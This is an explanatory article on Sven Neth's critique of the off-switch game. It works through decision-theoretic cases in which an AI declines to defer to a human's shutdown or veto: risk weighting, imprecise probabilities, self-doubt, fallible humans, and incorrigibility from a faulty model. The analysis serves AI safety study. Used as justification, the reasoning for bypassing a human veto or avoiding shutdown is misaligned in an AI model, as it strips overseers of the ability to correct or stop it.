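# Sven Neth's "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed": a critique of the off-switch game

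## What is the off-switch game, and what was it said to guarantee?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), by the University of Pittsburgh philosopher Sven Neth, critiques a result about whether an intelligent machine will let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley proved in a small model that a machine has reason to allow this if it serves a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. Neth argues that the proof needs strong assumptions about how the machine decides and what it can find out, and that if these fail, the machine may go ahead without asking. Neth posted the paper on arXiv in February 2025, and PhilPeople's *University of Pittsburgh Department of Philosophy* page lists its publication that year in *Philosophical Studies* 182(7), pages 1919–1931.

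### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Designers of AI systems have usually given a machine an objective and left it to find the best way of achieving it. This has an awkward consequence for off switches. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no fear of death, but it will fetch no coffee once someone has turned it off, so a robot capable enough to work this out has a reason to disable the switch. Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008: whatever the goal, staying in operation usually helps to achieve it. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people cannot simply rely on turning off the power, as Alan Turing had suggested in 1951. (Stuart Russell is one of the four authors of the 2017 result and its best-known advocate.)

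An obvious fix is to tell the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, replies that a robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried the subtler approach of adjusting the machine's utility function, the numbers by which it ranks outcomes, so that it would accept shutdown. The best they could get was a machine with no preference about whether it was shut down.

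Russell and his colleagues' proposed solution is to give the machine the goal of satisfying a human's preferences, without it fully knowing at first what those are. If the human reaches for the off switch, the machine then has evidence that it was about to do something the human would not want.

Russell calls a situation of this kind an assistance game. The human acts on her preferences, and the machine tries to satisfy them without fully knowing them. Assistance games were originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. It is cooperative here because the human knows the machine is watching and can adjust her behaviour to teach it. The machine starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to her possible preferences, and revises them as she acts.

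A toy example shows how the human can teach the machine, here named Alice and Rob, as in Neth's paper. Alice values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, while Rob knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Alice makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then Rob makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If Rob weren't involved, Alice would make two staples, worth $1.02. But Rob would take that as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, Rob makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Alice therefore does better by making the slightly less valuable pair, because of what Rob learns from it. The dollar figures come from slides for a talk by Russell that the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online.

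### The rules

The off-switch game is an assistance game cut down to a single decision. Rob has some action *a* in view. Write U_a for the utility that Alice would get from it: positive if she is better off with the action than without it, negative if she is worse off. Rob does not know U_a and moves first, with three options:

- act at once, which bypasses Alice (disabling the off switch is one way to do this);
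- do nothing, which amounts to switching itself off;
- defer, which means proposing *a* and waiting for Alice to approve or reject it.

In the model, rejecting the proposal represents pressing the off switch. Rob's payoff is defined to equal Alice's, so one table covers both.

| Rob's choice | If Alice would reject | If Alice would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
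| Defer | 0 | U_a |

Deferring appeals to Rob because Alice knows something he does not. He could bring about either outcome of deferring without her help, but if he defers, she chooses between them.

### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the game with a personal assistant, Rob, that could book its user, Alice, into an expensive hotel. Rob's prior for U_a is uniform between −40 and 60, so every value in that range is equally likely. Rob compares its options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. With only those two options, Rob would book, at a 40% risk of leaving Alice worse off.

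Now let Rob ask first. Six tenths of the range lies above zero, so Rob expects a yes with probability 0.6. If Alice does say yes, U_a must lie between 0 and 60, which averages 30. If she says no, nothing happens and the payoff is 0. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which beats booking by 8. The 8 is the harm that Alice's veto prevents: a 0.4 chance of a bad booking, times an average loss of 20.

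Neth then makes Rob more confident. The prior now runs from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40. Deferring is worth

0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5.

Rob still asks, but asking gains it only half a unit, a little over 1% of what booking is worth. The gain also shrinks faster than Rob's doubt. For a uniform prior 100 units wide that reaches *m* units below zero (with *m* under 50), the gain from asking is *m*²/200. This is 8 when *m* is 40, 0.5 when *m* is 10, and 0.005 when *m* is 1 and Rob is 99% sure.

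Even a small inconvenience to Alice can outweigh a margin this thin. In Neth's version, if answering questions took time that was worth more than half a unit to her, Rob would book without asking. Russell discusses this kind of inconvenience and accepts the outcome because Alice's time is one of the things she cares about. That seems right for hotels, but it means that Rob has the least incentive to ask when he is most confident, whether or not his confidence is deserved.

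### The theorem

The general result concerns the gap between deferring and the better of Rob's other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this gap Δ:

Δ = (expected utility of deferring) − max{E[U_a], 0},

where E[U_a] is the expected utility of acting at once. Their Theorem 1 supposes that Alice follows a rational policy, approving *a* if U_a ≥ 0 and rejecting it otherwise. Two things then follow.

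1. Δ ≥ 0. Deferring is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing.
2. If Rob's prior gives some probability to U_a > 0 and some to U_a < 0, then Δ > 0. Deferring is strictly the best option.

The proof is short. Split Rob's expectations into the good cases and the bad ones. Let G be the contribution of the good cases, the probability that U_a is positive times its average value when it is. Let L be the size of the contribution of the bad cases, the probability that U_a is negative times the average loss when it is. Acting at once collects both, so it is worth G − L. Doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a rational Alice is worth G, because she lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats doing nothing by G, so that

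Δ = min{G, L}.

Neither number can be negative, and both are positive whenever Rob thinks that the action might help and might hurt. In Russell's hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8. In Neth's example, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the argument holds even when Rob is highly confident that the action is good. Rob's confidence does affect the size of Δ. When they plotted Δ for bell-shaped priors, it grew as the prior spread out and shrank as the expected value of the action moved away from zero.

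The theorem depends on the link between Alice's answer and U_a. If a coin toss decided whether Rob could go ahead in Russell's example, deferring to the coin would be worth 5 on average, while booking at once would be worth 10. Likewise, a machine has no reason to leave itself open to any other random interruption unrelated to Alice's preferences, such as a lightning strike. Alice's veto is worth having because it carries information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their reasoning to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse.

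Without uncertainty, Rob has no reason to prefer deferring to Alice. By their Corollary 1, if Rob is certain of the value of U_a, deferring is optimal if and only if Alice is rational. Suppose Rob is certain the hotel is worth exactly 10 to Alice. If she is sure to approve, asking is also worth 10, and Rob has no reason to prefer either course. If there is a 1% chance that she rejects the booking by mistake, asking is worth 9.9, so Rob books without asking. The proposal therefore needs the machine to remain uncertain, because a machine that is certain of what Alice wants can at best be indifferent to her veto.

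### What was built on it

The 2017 paper makes fairly measured claims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs", and they call systems with such uncertainty a promising area for research. They write that the machine's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about a person's preferences and from the assumption that the person is effective at choosing in line with them. They also warn against making the machine as uncertain as possible, since a machine that badly underrates its own knowledge is of little use.

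"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges some limits of its model. The game involves only one decision, and Alice's answer is Rob's only source of information about U_a. The paper notes that if Rob could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out what she prefers, and then decide for itself.

Russell gives the result a larger role. In *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control", because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways. The game appears in a chapter titled "Provably Beneficial AI", Russell's name for the aim of building machines that can be proved to behave well towards humans. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* presents the off-switch example as at least one case of such a system. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem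 of Control*, a summary of the programme, describes the formal result as a "non-negative incentive" to allow shutdown, then states more broadly that the machine will in general defer to human control. That broader statement goes well beyond Theorem 1, which covers one decision and a rational human.

Russell acknowledges the gap between a model and the world. He calls "provably beneficial" an "aspiration rather than a promise", and compares the assumption of a rational human to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. He writes that a theorem is "only as good as the assumptions that go into it". He is still confident that the link between uncertainty and deference will hold in more realistic versions of the game.

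### The assumptions Neth picks out

Neth's critique is about whether that confidence is justified. It grants a good deal at the outset. Nothing in current designs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like "maximise expected utility", but Neth supposes for the sake of argument that it makes sense to describe AI agents by such rules. The complaint is that even on these terms the guarantee rests on three assumptions that real agents might well not meet:

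- Rob maximises expected utility. This is what makes 18 against 10 the right comparison. A decision rule that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would score the options differently.
- Rob is certain that it will update by conditionalization. To conditionalize on a piece of evidence is to replace each probability with the old probability given that evidence. In the hotel example, Rob does this when a yes from Alice narrows the range from between −40 and 60 to between 0 and 60. The assumption matters if Rob still has a choice to make after hearing her answer.
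- Rob has perfect access to Alice's preferences. A yes always means that she is no worse off with the hotel, a no always means that she would be worse off, and Rob has no doubt about either.

In the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state Alice's rationality as a condition of Theorem 1, then relax it by studying a "noisily rational" human, who sometimes chooses wrongly. They don't do the same for their assumptions about Rob's reasoning, which come from modelling the machine as an ideal Bayesian agent. Such an agent holds precise probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

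## Why might a machine refuse to learn what we want?

Rob has reason to ask Alice because he expects to do better once he knows what she wants. Neth first argues that a machine need not expect this, even if it reasons perfectly well. His argument targets the theorem about free information to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their own theorem.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931. Suppose an agent must pick one action *f* from a finite set. It can pick now, or it can first find out which of several possible pieces of evidence *E* is true, and then pick. Write EU(*f*) for the expected utility of *f* by the agent's present probabilities, and EU(*f* | *E*) for its expected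 utility once the agent has conditionalized on *E*. Good's theorem is that

Σ_E p(*E*) × max_f EU(*f* | *E*) ≥ max_f EU(*f*).

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if the same action is best no matter what the agent learns.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give a quick way to see why this is true, which works well for Russell's hotel:

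| | Alice says yes (0.6) | Alice says no (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Rob chooses now, he gets the average of the row he picks, which is at most 10. If he listens first, he picks the best entry in each column, 30 and 0, which average 18. Picking column by column can't do worse than sticking to one row, because Rob can still pick the same row in every column.

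The theorem needs several assumptions. Learning must be free, meaning that it changes the agent's probabilities but not its options or utilities. Neth notes that Rob's asking might change what Alice wants, but sets this aside. The agent must have exact probabilities and maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the best action. Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence must be true, and the agent must learn that one. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, describes someone who is 99% sure that a wall is red and knows that a white wall under red light would look the same. If seeing a red-looking wall counts as learning that it is red, this person will end up certain either way, and knows this in advance. Das argues that free evidence can be worth refusing in cases like this.

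Neth concentrates on the agent: how it weighs its options, whether its probabilities are exact, and whether it trusts its own updating.

### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility is called risk-weighted expected utility. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further possible gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), a function of the probability *p* of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, so the worst case weighs more heavily than it does in expected utility.

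Risk-weighted expected utility is attractive because it fits choices that many people make and are happy to defend. They take $1,000 for certain over a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of $2,000, but they prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, however it values money. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, the certain $1,000 has a value of 1,000 and the lottery about 990, while the 10% chance of $2,000 has a value of 20 and the 11% chance of $1,000 about 12.

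An invented example shows how the same rule could stop Rob from listening. Booking the hotel will give Alice either +1 or −1, and Rob puts the chance of +1 at 0.75. Whatever the truth is, Alice's answer matches it 60% of the time. Rob uses r(p) = p², so booking now scores

−1 + 0.75² × 2 = 0.125.

Now suppose that he listens first. A yes makes him more confident, and he books. A no lowers the chance that the hotel is good from 0.75 to two thirds, at which point booking scores about −0.11, and he does nothing. Before hearing the answer, then, Rob faces a 45% chance of +1, a 45% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of −1. This scores

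−1 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.45² × 1 = 0.0125,

a tenth of what he gets by booking at once. So Rob would rather not hear what Alice thinks. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would book even after a no, since a two-thirds chance of a good booking is still worth taking, and would lose nothing by listening.

Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the gains from accurate evidence. In the example, a no has a 30% chance of making Rob reject a hotel Alice would have liked, and only a 15% chance of saving her from a bad one.

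Someone who prefers the certain $1,000 above would rather not find out first whether they are in the 89% of cases where the lottery would also pay $1,000. If they learned that they weren't, the lottery would offer a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,000, and they would switch to it. Finding out first therefore amounts to choosing the lottery, which they currently think is worse. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that every theory permitting this pair of preferences leads people to prefer not to know in one of the two choices.

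Rob avoids Alice's answer because he predicts that he would change his mind if she said no. If he could resolve beforehand to book regardless of what she said, and stick to it, listening would score 0.125 again. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that "resolute" agents can always take free evidence, "albeit somewhat trivially". But this would do little for Alice, because her answer would make no difference.

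### Doing without exact probabilities

Rob may have too little evidence to put exact probabilities on Alice's preferences, and a designer might want him to recognise this. A common proposal is to represent his beliefs by a set of probability functions that each fit what he knows. Agents with such beliefs can also have reason to avoid information.

In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will be drawn from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. The agent can then learn, for free, which urn the coin picked. Once it does, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3.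 This effect, in which accurate information makes an exact probability completely vague, is called dilation.

The agent's next choice depends on its decision rule. Under one rule, gamma-maximin, the agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the probability functions in the set. It would then take the bet if it didn't know the urn, but turn it down and get 0 if it did. Foreseeing this, it would give up anything up to 1 to avoid finding out. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict.

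Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule than gamma-maximin. Their rule excludes an option only if some alternative beats it according to every probability function in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows it. They think that permission is acceptable. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld considered a stricter standard, on which a theory of rational choice should neither require nor permit such payments. The only theory they knew of that met this standard was Bayesian decision theory with a single well-behaved prior.

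A machine that is free not to ask might not ask, which is enough to break the off-switch game's guarantee. But this problem is much easier to fix than the one gamma-maximin creates. If listening is always permitted, a designer can add a rule that the machine listens whenever its other principles leave the choice open. Such a rule doesn't help with gamma-maximin, because the machine strictly prefers not to learn.

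An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that if these decision rules make machines riskier, perhaps we shouldn't use them, and should accept machines that are insensitive to risk and ambiguity. Neth calls this reasonable but replies that many people are sensitive to both and might want machines acting for them to share those attitudes, so giving that up would be a significant loss. That seems right, but a designer could choose to accept the loss, and for a machine capable of serious damage a dependable off switch might well be worth it. The referee's proposal would not help, however, with a machine that maximises expected utility with exact probabilities and doubts its own reasoning.

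### Doubting one's own updating

Neth made the case about self-doubt at length in *Rational Aversion to Information* (*The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2023). Good's proof requires both that the agent will conditionalize and that it is certain of this beforehand. An agent that always updates perfectly might still suspect that it won't, and that suspicion alone can make it refuse free information.

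Neth's main example is about Ann, who knows that someone will flip a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can play safe and get nothing. Any bet is worth −$0.50 to her, so she plays safe. She can also look at the first flip before deciding. If she conditionalizes, looking will make no difference, because the flips are independent. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second flip will differ from the first. She would then make a bet that she now considers bad. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, compared with 0 for not looking.

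Ann can learn nothing from the first flip in that example, so Neth adds one in which the coin has an unknown bias, and a first flip of heads should raise her confidence in a second to two thirds. That makes an even-money $1 bet on heads worth about 33 cents. Ann worries that she will overreact, become 90% confident and make a much bigger bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which she now values at −$2. (Her confidence would have to be very slightly above 90%, since at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good.) If she overreacts with probability ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is positive only if ε is less than one seventh.

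So a little self-doubt doesn't make an agent avoid information in general, but Neth proves that for every agent that isn't certain to conditionalize, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information. The proof constructs a bet the agent might wrongly take. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.6, but the agent might end up believing it to degree 0.7. If the bet is worth taking only above 0.65, learning the evidence can't help the agent and might lead it to take the bet. The theorem assumes that the agent's mistakes aren't correlated with which action is actually best, as they would be if its failures to conditionalize somehow tracked the truth.

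People often act as if they had this kind of doubt. A teacher who marks essays without looking at the names turns down free information, and a good explanation is that the teacher doesn't trust himself to give it the right weight.

Neth gives two reasons to expect similar doubts in machines. The first is that conditionalizing can be hard to compute. Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities as a graph. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many notoriously difficult ones. Later work showed that even approximating the answer is NP-hard, and that with continuous quantities there may be no general procedure for computing it. The second reason is that a machine is a physical object that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced machine would presumably know this about itself.

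The argument from malfunction seems the stronger of the two, because no amount of computing power makes a machine immune to faults. The other argument relies on NP-hardness, which concerns the worst cases, and many particular updates are easy. Rob's is trivial, since he only has to cross out the negative values when he hears yes.

If a designer built a machine that was certain it would conditionalize, Good's argument would apply to it, even if the certainty were misplaced. Neth objects that conditionalizing can never raise a probability of zero. If the machine starts out certain and does conditionalize, nothing it learns can persuade it that its updating might fail, not even good evidence that it is about to. Such a machine might be more willing to listen to Alice, but only because it couldn't take seriously the real possibility that its updating will fail.

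### What does it mean to defer?

How much of this applies to the off switch depends on what happens after Alice answers. Neth notes in a footnote that her answer might take effect automatically, as it would if she cut the power, or Rob might hear it and then decide for himself what to do. The difference doesn't matter in the original game, because Alice is always right and Rob would do as she said anyway.

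Suppose that Alice is always right and her answer takes effect automatically. By the payoff table, deferring then yields max(U_a, 0), which matches booking if the hotel is good for her and doing nothing if it is bad. Rob can see, without using any probabilities, that deferring never leaves him worse off than either alternative. If it also sometimes does better, decision theorists say that it weakly dominates the others. An agent that respects dominance has no reason to refuse such an option, however much it dislikes risk and however vague its beliefs are.

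The economist Edward Schlee proved a closely related result. *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* (1991) shows that an agent never has reason to refuse perfect information, meaning information that completely settles the relevant uncertainty, as long as the agent respects a weak form of dominance. His earlier paper, *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory* (1990), reached the same conclusion for the family of theories that includes Buchak's, and found that imperfect information could still have negative value. Alice's yes isn't quite perfect information, since it tells Rob that the hotel is good for her but not how good. But Rob is choosing only between booking and doing nothing, so he only needs to know whether the hotel is good for her.

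Risk weighting and vague probabilities therefore can't give Rob a reason to refuse an infallible Alice. This is still true if he chooses after hearing her answer, because he then knows whether booking would leave her worse off.

Self-doubt is different because it can only count against deferring if Rob gets to choose after hearing Alice's answer. If her answer takes effect automatically, he never acts on his updated beliefs, so it doesn't matter whether he trusts them. Even when he does get to choose, the kind of doubt in Neth's theorem isn't enough, because Neth assumes that an agent is at least certain of whatever it has just learned. After an infallible yes, Rob may badly misjudge how much Alice would like the hotel, but he will still know that she is no worse off with it, and he will book. The theorem shows that self-doubt causes trouble for some set of options, but it doesn't for these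 two when Alice is infallible. It would if a yes also left Rob free to book the penthouse for a month, because he could then overreact to her answer as Ann might to the coin.

Rob might also assign a probability ε to a simpler fault, in which Alice's answer, whatever it is, stops him from updating and leaves him doing nothing. Listening is then worth 18(1 − ε) in Russell's version of the hotel example, and Rob prefers to book at once only if ε is above 44%. In Neth's version, where Rob starts out more confident, an ε of about 1.2% is enough to make him prefer booking at once.

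Alice's reliability matters a good deal to an agent that is sensitive to risk. In the risk-weighted example above, if Rob can listen and then choose, he avoids her answer only when she is right between about 55% and 70% of the time. Below about 55%, he would book even after a no, so hearing her answer does no harm. If her answer takes effect automatically, he refuses to defer whenever she is right less than about 70% of the time. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same prior would refuse at anything below 75%, so in this case worrying about the worst outcome makes Rob slightly more willing to leave the decision to Alice.

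## Why might a machine that wants to learn still not defer?

In Neth's second argument, Rob maximises expected utility with exact probabilities and is certain that he will conditionalize, so he has none of the traits that made him avoid information in the first argument. The problem is now that Alice's answer may not match what she wants.

Neth describes several ways this could happen. Rob might mishear Alice over a noisy line, so he learns only that it sounded as if she said yes. Better equipment could fix that, but it wouldn't help if Alice lied about what she wanted, deceived herself about it, or gave a misleading answer for strategic reasons.

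Strategic answers are the least convincing of these within the off-switch game, because Rob's payoff is Alice's payoff and misleading him would usually hurt her. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version in which the human first sends the robot a sample of her preferences, and they conclude that she does best to send an honest message. They note, however, that a human who makes random errors could sometimes gain by misleading the robot in a single round. Outside the model, Alice might doubt that Rob shares her goals, which could give her a reason to mislead him.

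### How many mistakes will Rob put up with?

Neth returns to the confident Rob, whose prior for the hotel runs from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The first term comes from the good bookings Alice approves, and the second from the bad ones she approves by mistake. The total drops below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. So if Rob thinks Alice's answers are wrong one time in fifty, he books without asking.

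Perhaps 1.2% is too pessimistic about Alice. Neth replies that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough Rob will stop deferring. To see how confident he must be, let *p* be the chance that Alice wants the hotel, m⁺ her average gain if she does, and m⁻ her average loss if she doesn't. As long as booking beats doing nothing, Rob stops deferring when ε exceeds

(1 − *p*)m⁻ / (*p*·m⁺ + (1 − *p*)m⁻).

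The top line is the harm that a perfect veto would prevent. The bottom line is what a wrong answer costs on average.

| Rob's prior | Chance that Alice wants the hotel | Error rate above which Rob stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | about 0.01% |

The middle figure is Neth's, and the other two come from putting the ranges into the formula. In the last row, one wrong answer in ten thousand is enough to make asking pointless.

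The risk of being switched off by mistake is almost all that deters the confident Rob from deferring to Alice, because her mistaken approvals only let him do what he would have done anyway. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, had already worked out the robot's best choice for any prior, with separate error rates for good and bad actions. They treat a fallible human as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. By their rule, if Alice never rejects a good hotel but approves half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 40.25 to Rob, and he still asks. If she catches every bad hotel but rejects 2% of the good ones, deferring is worth 39.69, and he doesn't ask.

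### Listening without obeying

Rob's refusal to defer is consistent with Good's theorem, even though he meets all its conditions and is turning down a free answer. The theorem covers only the information he would gain, and deferring also takes away a choice because he has to do what Alice says.

Suppose that ε is 0.02, so that deferring is worth 39.68. If Rob could instead hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, he would hear a no with probability 0.116. He would then be about 84% sure that she didn't want the hotel. But a good hotel gains her 45 on average and a bad one loses her only 5, so booking would still be worth about 2.8. He would therefore book after a no as well as after a yes. This makes listening worth 40, the same as booking at once, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

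Deferring and booking lead to different outcomes only if Alice says no. So when booking is Rob's first choice, he prefers to defer exactly when a no would change his mind. In this example, a no would have to leave him more than 90% sure that she didn't want the hotel. Rob therefore agrees in advance to Alice's veto only over things he would drop anyway once he heard her objection. Neth concludes that a machine can prefer to learn without preferring to defer, and that it is no improvement if Rob listens to Alice and then ignores her.

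### The toddler in the car

The 2017 paper assumes perfect access to Alice's preferences only for Theorem 1. In a later section on humans who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red ...".

Their noisily rational human makes fewer mistakes the more is at stake. The probability that she approves an action is

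π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss. Their Theorem 2 gives the advantage of deferring over Rob's next best option when his prior is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

The first term is the benefit of asking. The variance σ² measures how unsure Rob is, and π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely Alice is to approve if the action becomes slightly better for her. E[π′] averages that slope over Rob's prior, so the term is large when Rob is unsure and Alice's answers track her interests. The second term is the downside of asking. C is the event that Alice corrects Rob by overruling what he would have done on his own best guess, and |μ| is what he would expect to lose from each correction if her answers were random.

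For example, suppose the prior has mean 10 and standard deviation 20. If Alice is perfectly rational, the benefit is about 7.0. She overrules Rob 31% of the time, which loses about 3.1, so deferring is better by about 4. If she tosses a coin, the slope is zero, so there is no benefit, and she overrules him half the time, so deferring is worse by 5. In the toddler's case, the car is nearly certain what to do (low σ) and the passenger is very unreliable (high β), so Δ is negative.

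Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already accepted that a machine might not defer, and thought that it sometimes shouldn't. Neth's example shows that even slight human unreliability can be enough to stop a machine from deferring, so the human doesn't have to be anything like a toddler.

The error rate at which Rob stops deferring depends on which mistakes Alice makes. Neth's Alice is equally likely to be wrong whatever is at stake, while a noisily rational Alice is mostly wrong about hotels that hardly matter to her. If Neth's confident Rob faces a noisily rational Alice, a numerical solution shows that he stops deferring once β reaches about 6.6. She then has an 18% chance of giving the wrong answer about a hotel worth 10 to her, but only about a 0.1% chance if it is worth 45. Her overall error rate is about 8%, more than six times what Rob would accept from Neth's Alice, because her average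 mistake loses her about 6 instead of 41. If all her mistakes were rejections of the hotels she would have liked best, Rob would stop deferring at an error rate of about 0.6%.

Errors made mostly when little is at stake seem a good model of haste or inattention. They fit Neth's other cases less well, because a noisy line is as likely to garble important answers as trivial ones, and people may deceive themselves most about things that matter to them. Even with a noisily rational Alice, Rob tolerates fewer errors as he becomes more confident. For the prior from −1 to 99, he tolerates an overall error rate of at most about 0.8%.

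Alice can also give the wrong answer while being honest and perfectly rational, if Rob knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the machine knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

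| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human does best to approve only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. She can't tell whether the code is old or new, so this policy blocks old code on the old system, where it works. The two of them do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of 1.75.

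### When the machine has the wrong model

In these examples, Rob correctly estimates how often Alice errs. A designer might instead build him to assume, wrongly, that her answers are never misleading, but Neth doubts that this would work. Training may not allow that kind of control over what a machine believes, and a machine that can't account for people misleading it would do badly at many useful tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Neth adds in a footnote, citing two papers, that inaccurate models can themselves cause failures of deference.

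The first is *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers her preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. If its model of her is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better unless she is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones available.

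They then gave the robot a faulty model. The value of each action depended on ten features, but the robot's model might have fewer or more. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that blindly followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A missing feature could cause trouble for Alice. If Rob's model covers price and location but not noise, and she turns down a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub, he will assume she made a mistake.

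Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the robot's model is missing relevant features. For a trial period (ten orders in their simulation), the robot obeys every order. It also checks whether each order, taken alone, would have led it to choose the same action. With the estimation method they recommend, the two should nearly always match if the model has all the relevant features. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

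The second paper, Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), considers a programming error. A machine can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. The human knows which, while the machine knows only the probabilities. But there is a 10% chance that its programmers have made a sign error, in which case it values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky option whatever the human says. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the average value of the game negative.

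The faulty machine would ignore an added shutdown command because it expects to do better that way, but hard-coding it to obey helps. The human can then order the safe option and shut the machine down if it heads for the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9. This still fails if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where she could shut it down.

Carey's machine is uncertain about what the human wants, as the 2017 proposal requires, but it is wrong about a part of its model that it doesn't doubt. The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar gap. Carey imagines a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as the same action. It would predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the trial, and then carry out the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify,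 that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

### Is Rob simply right?

An anonymous referee raised the obvious objection to Neth that Rob shouldn't always defer to Alice's answers if they are unreliable. Milli and colleagues make a similar point, and few people would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler.

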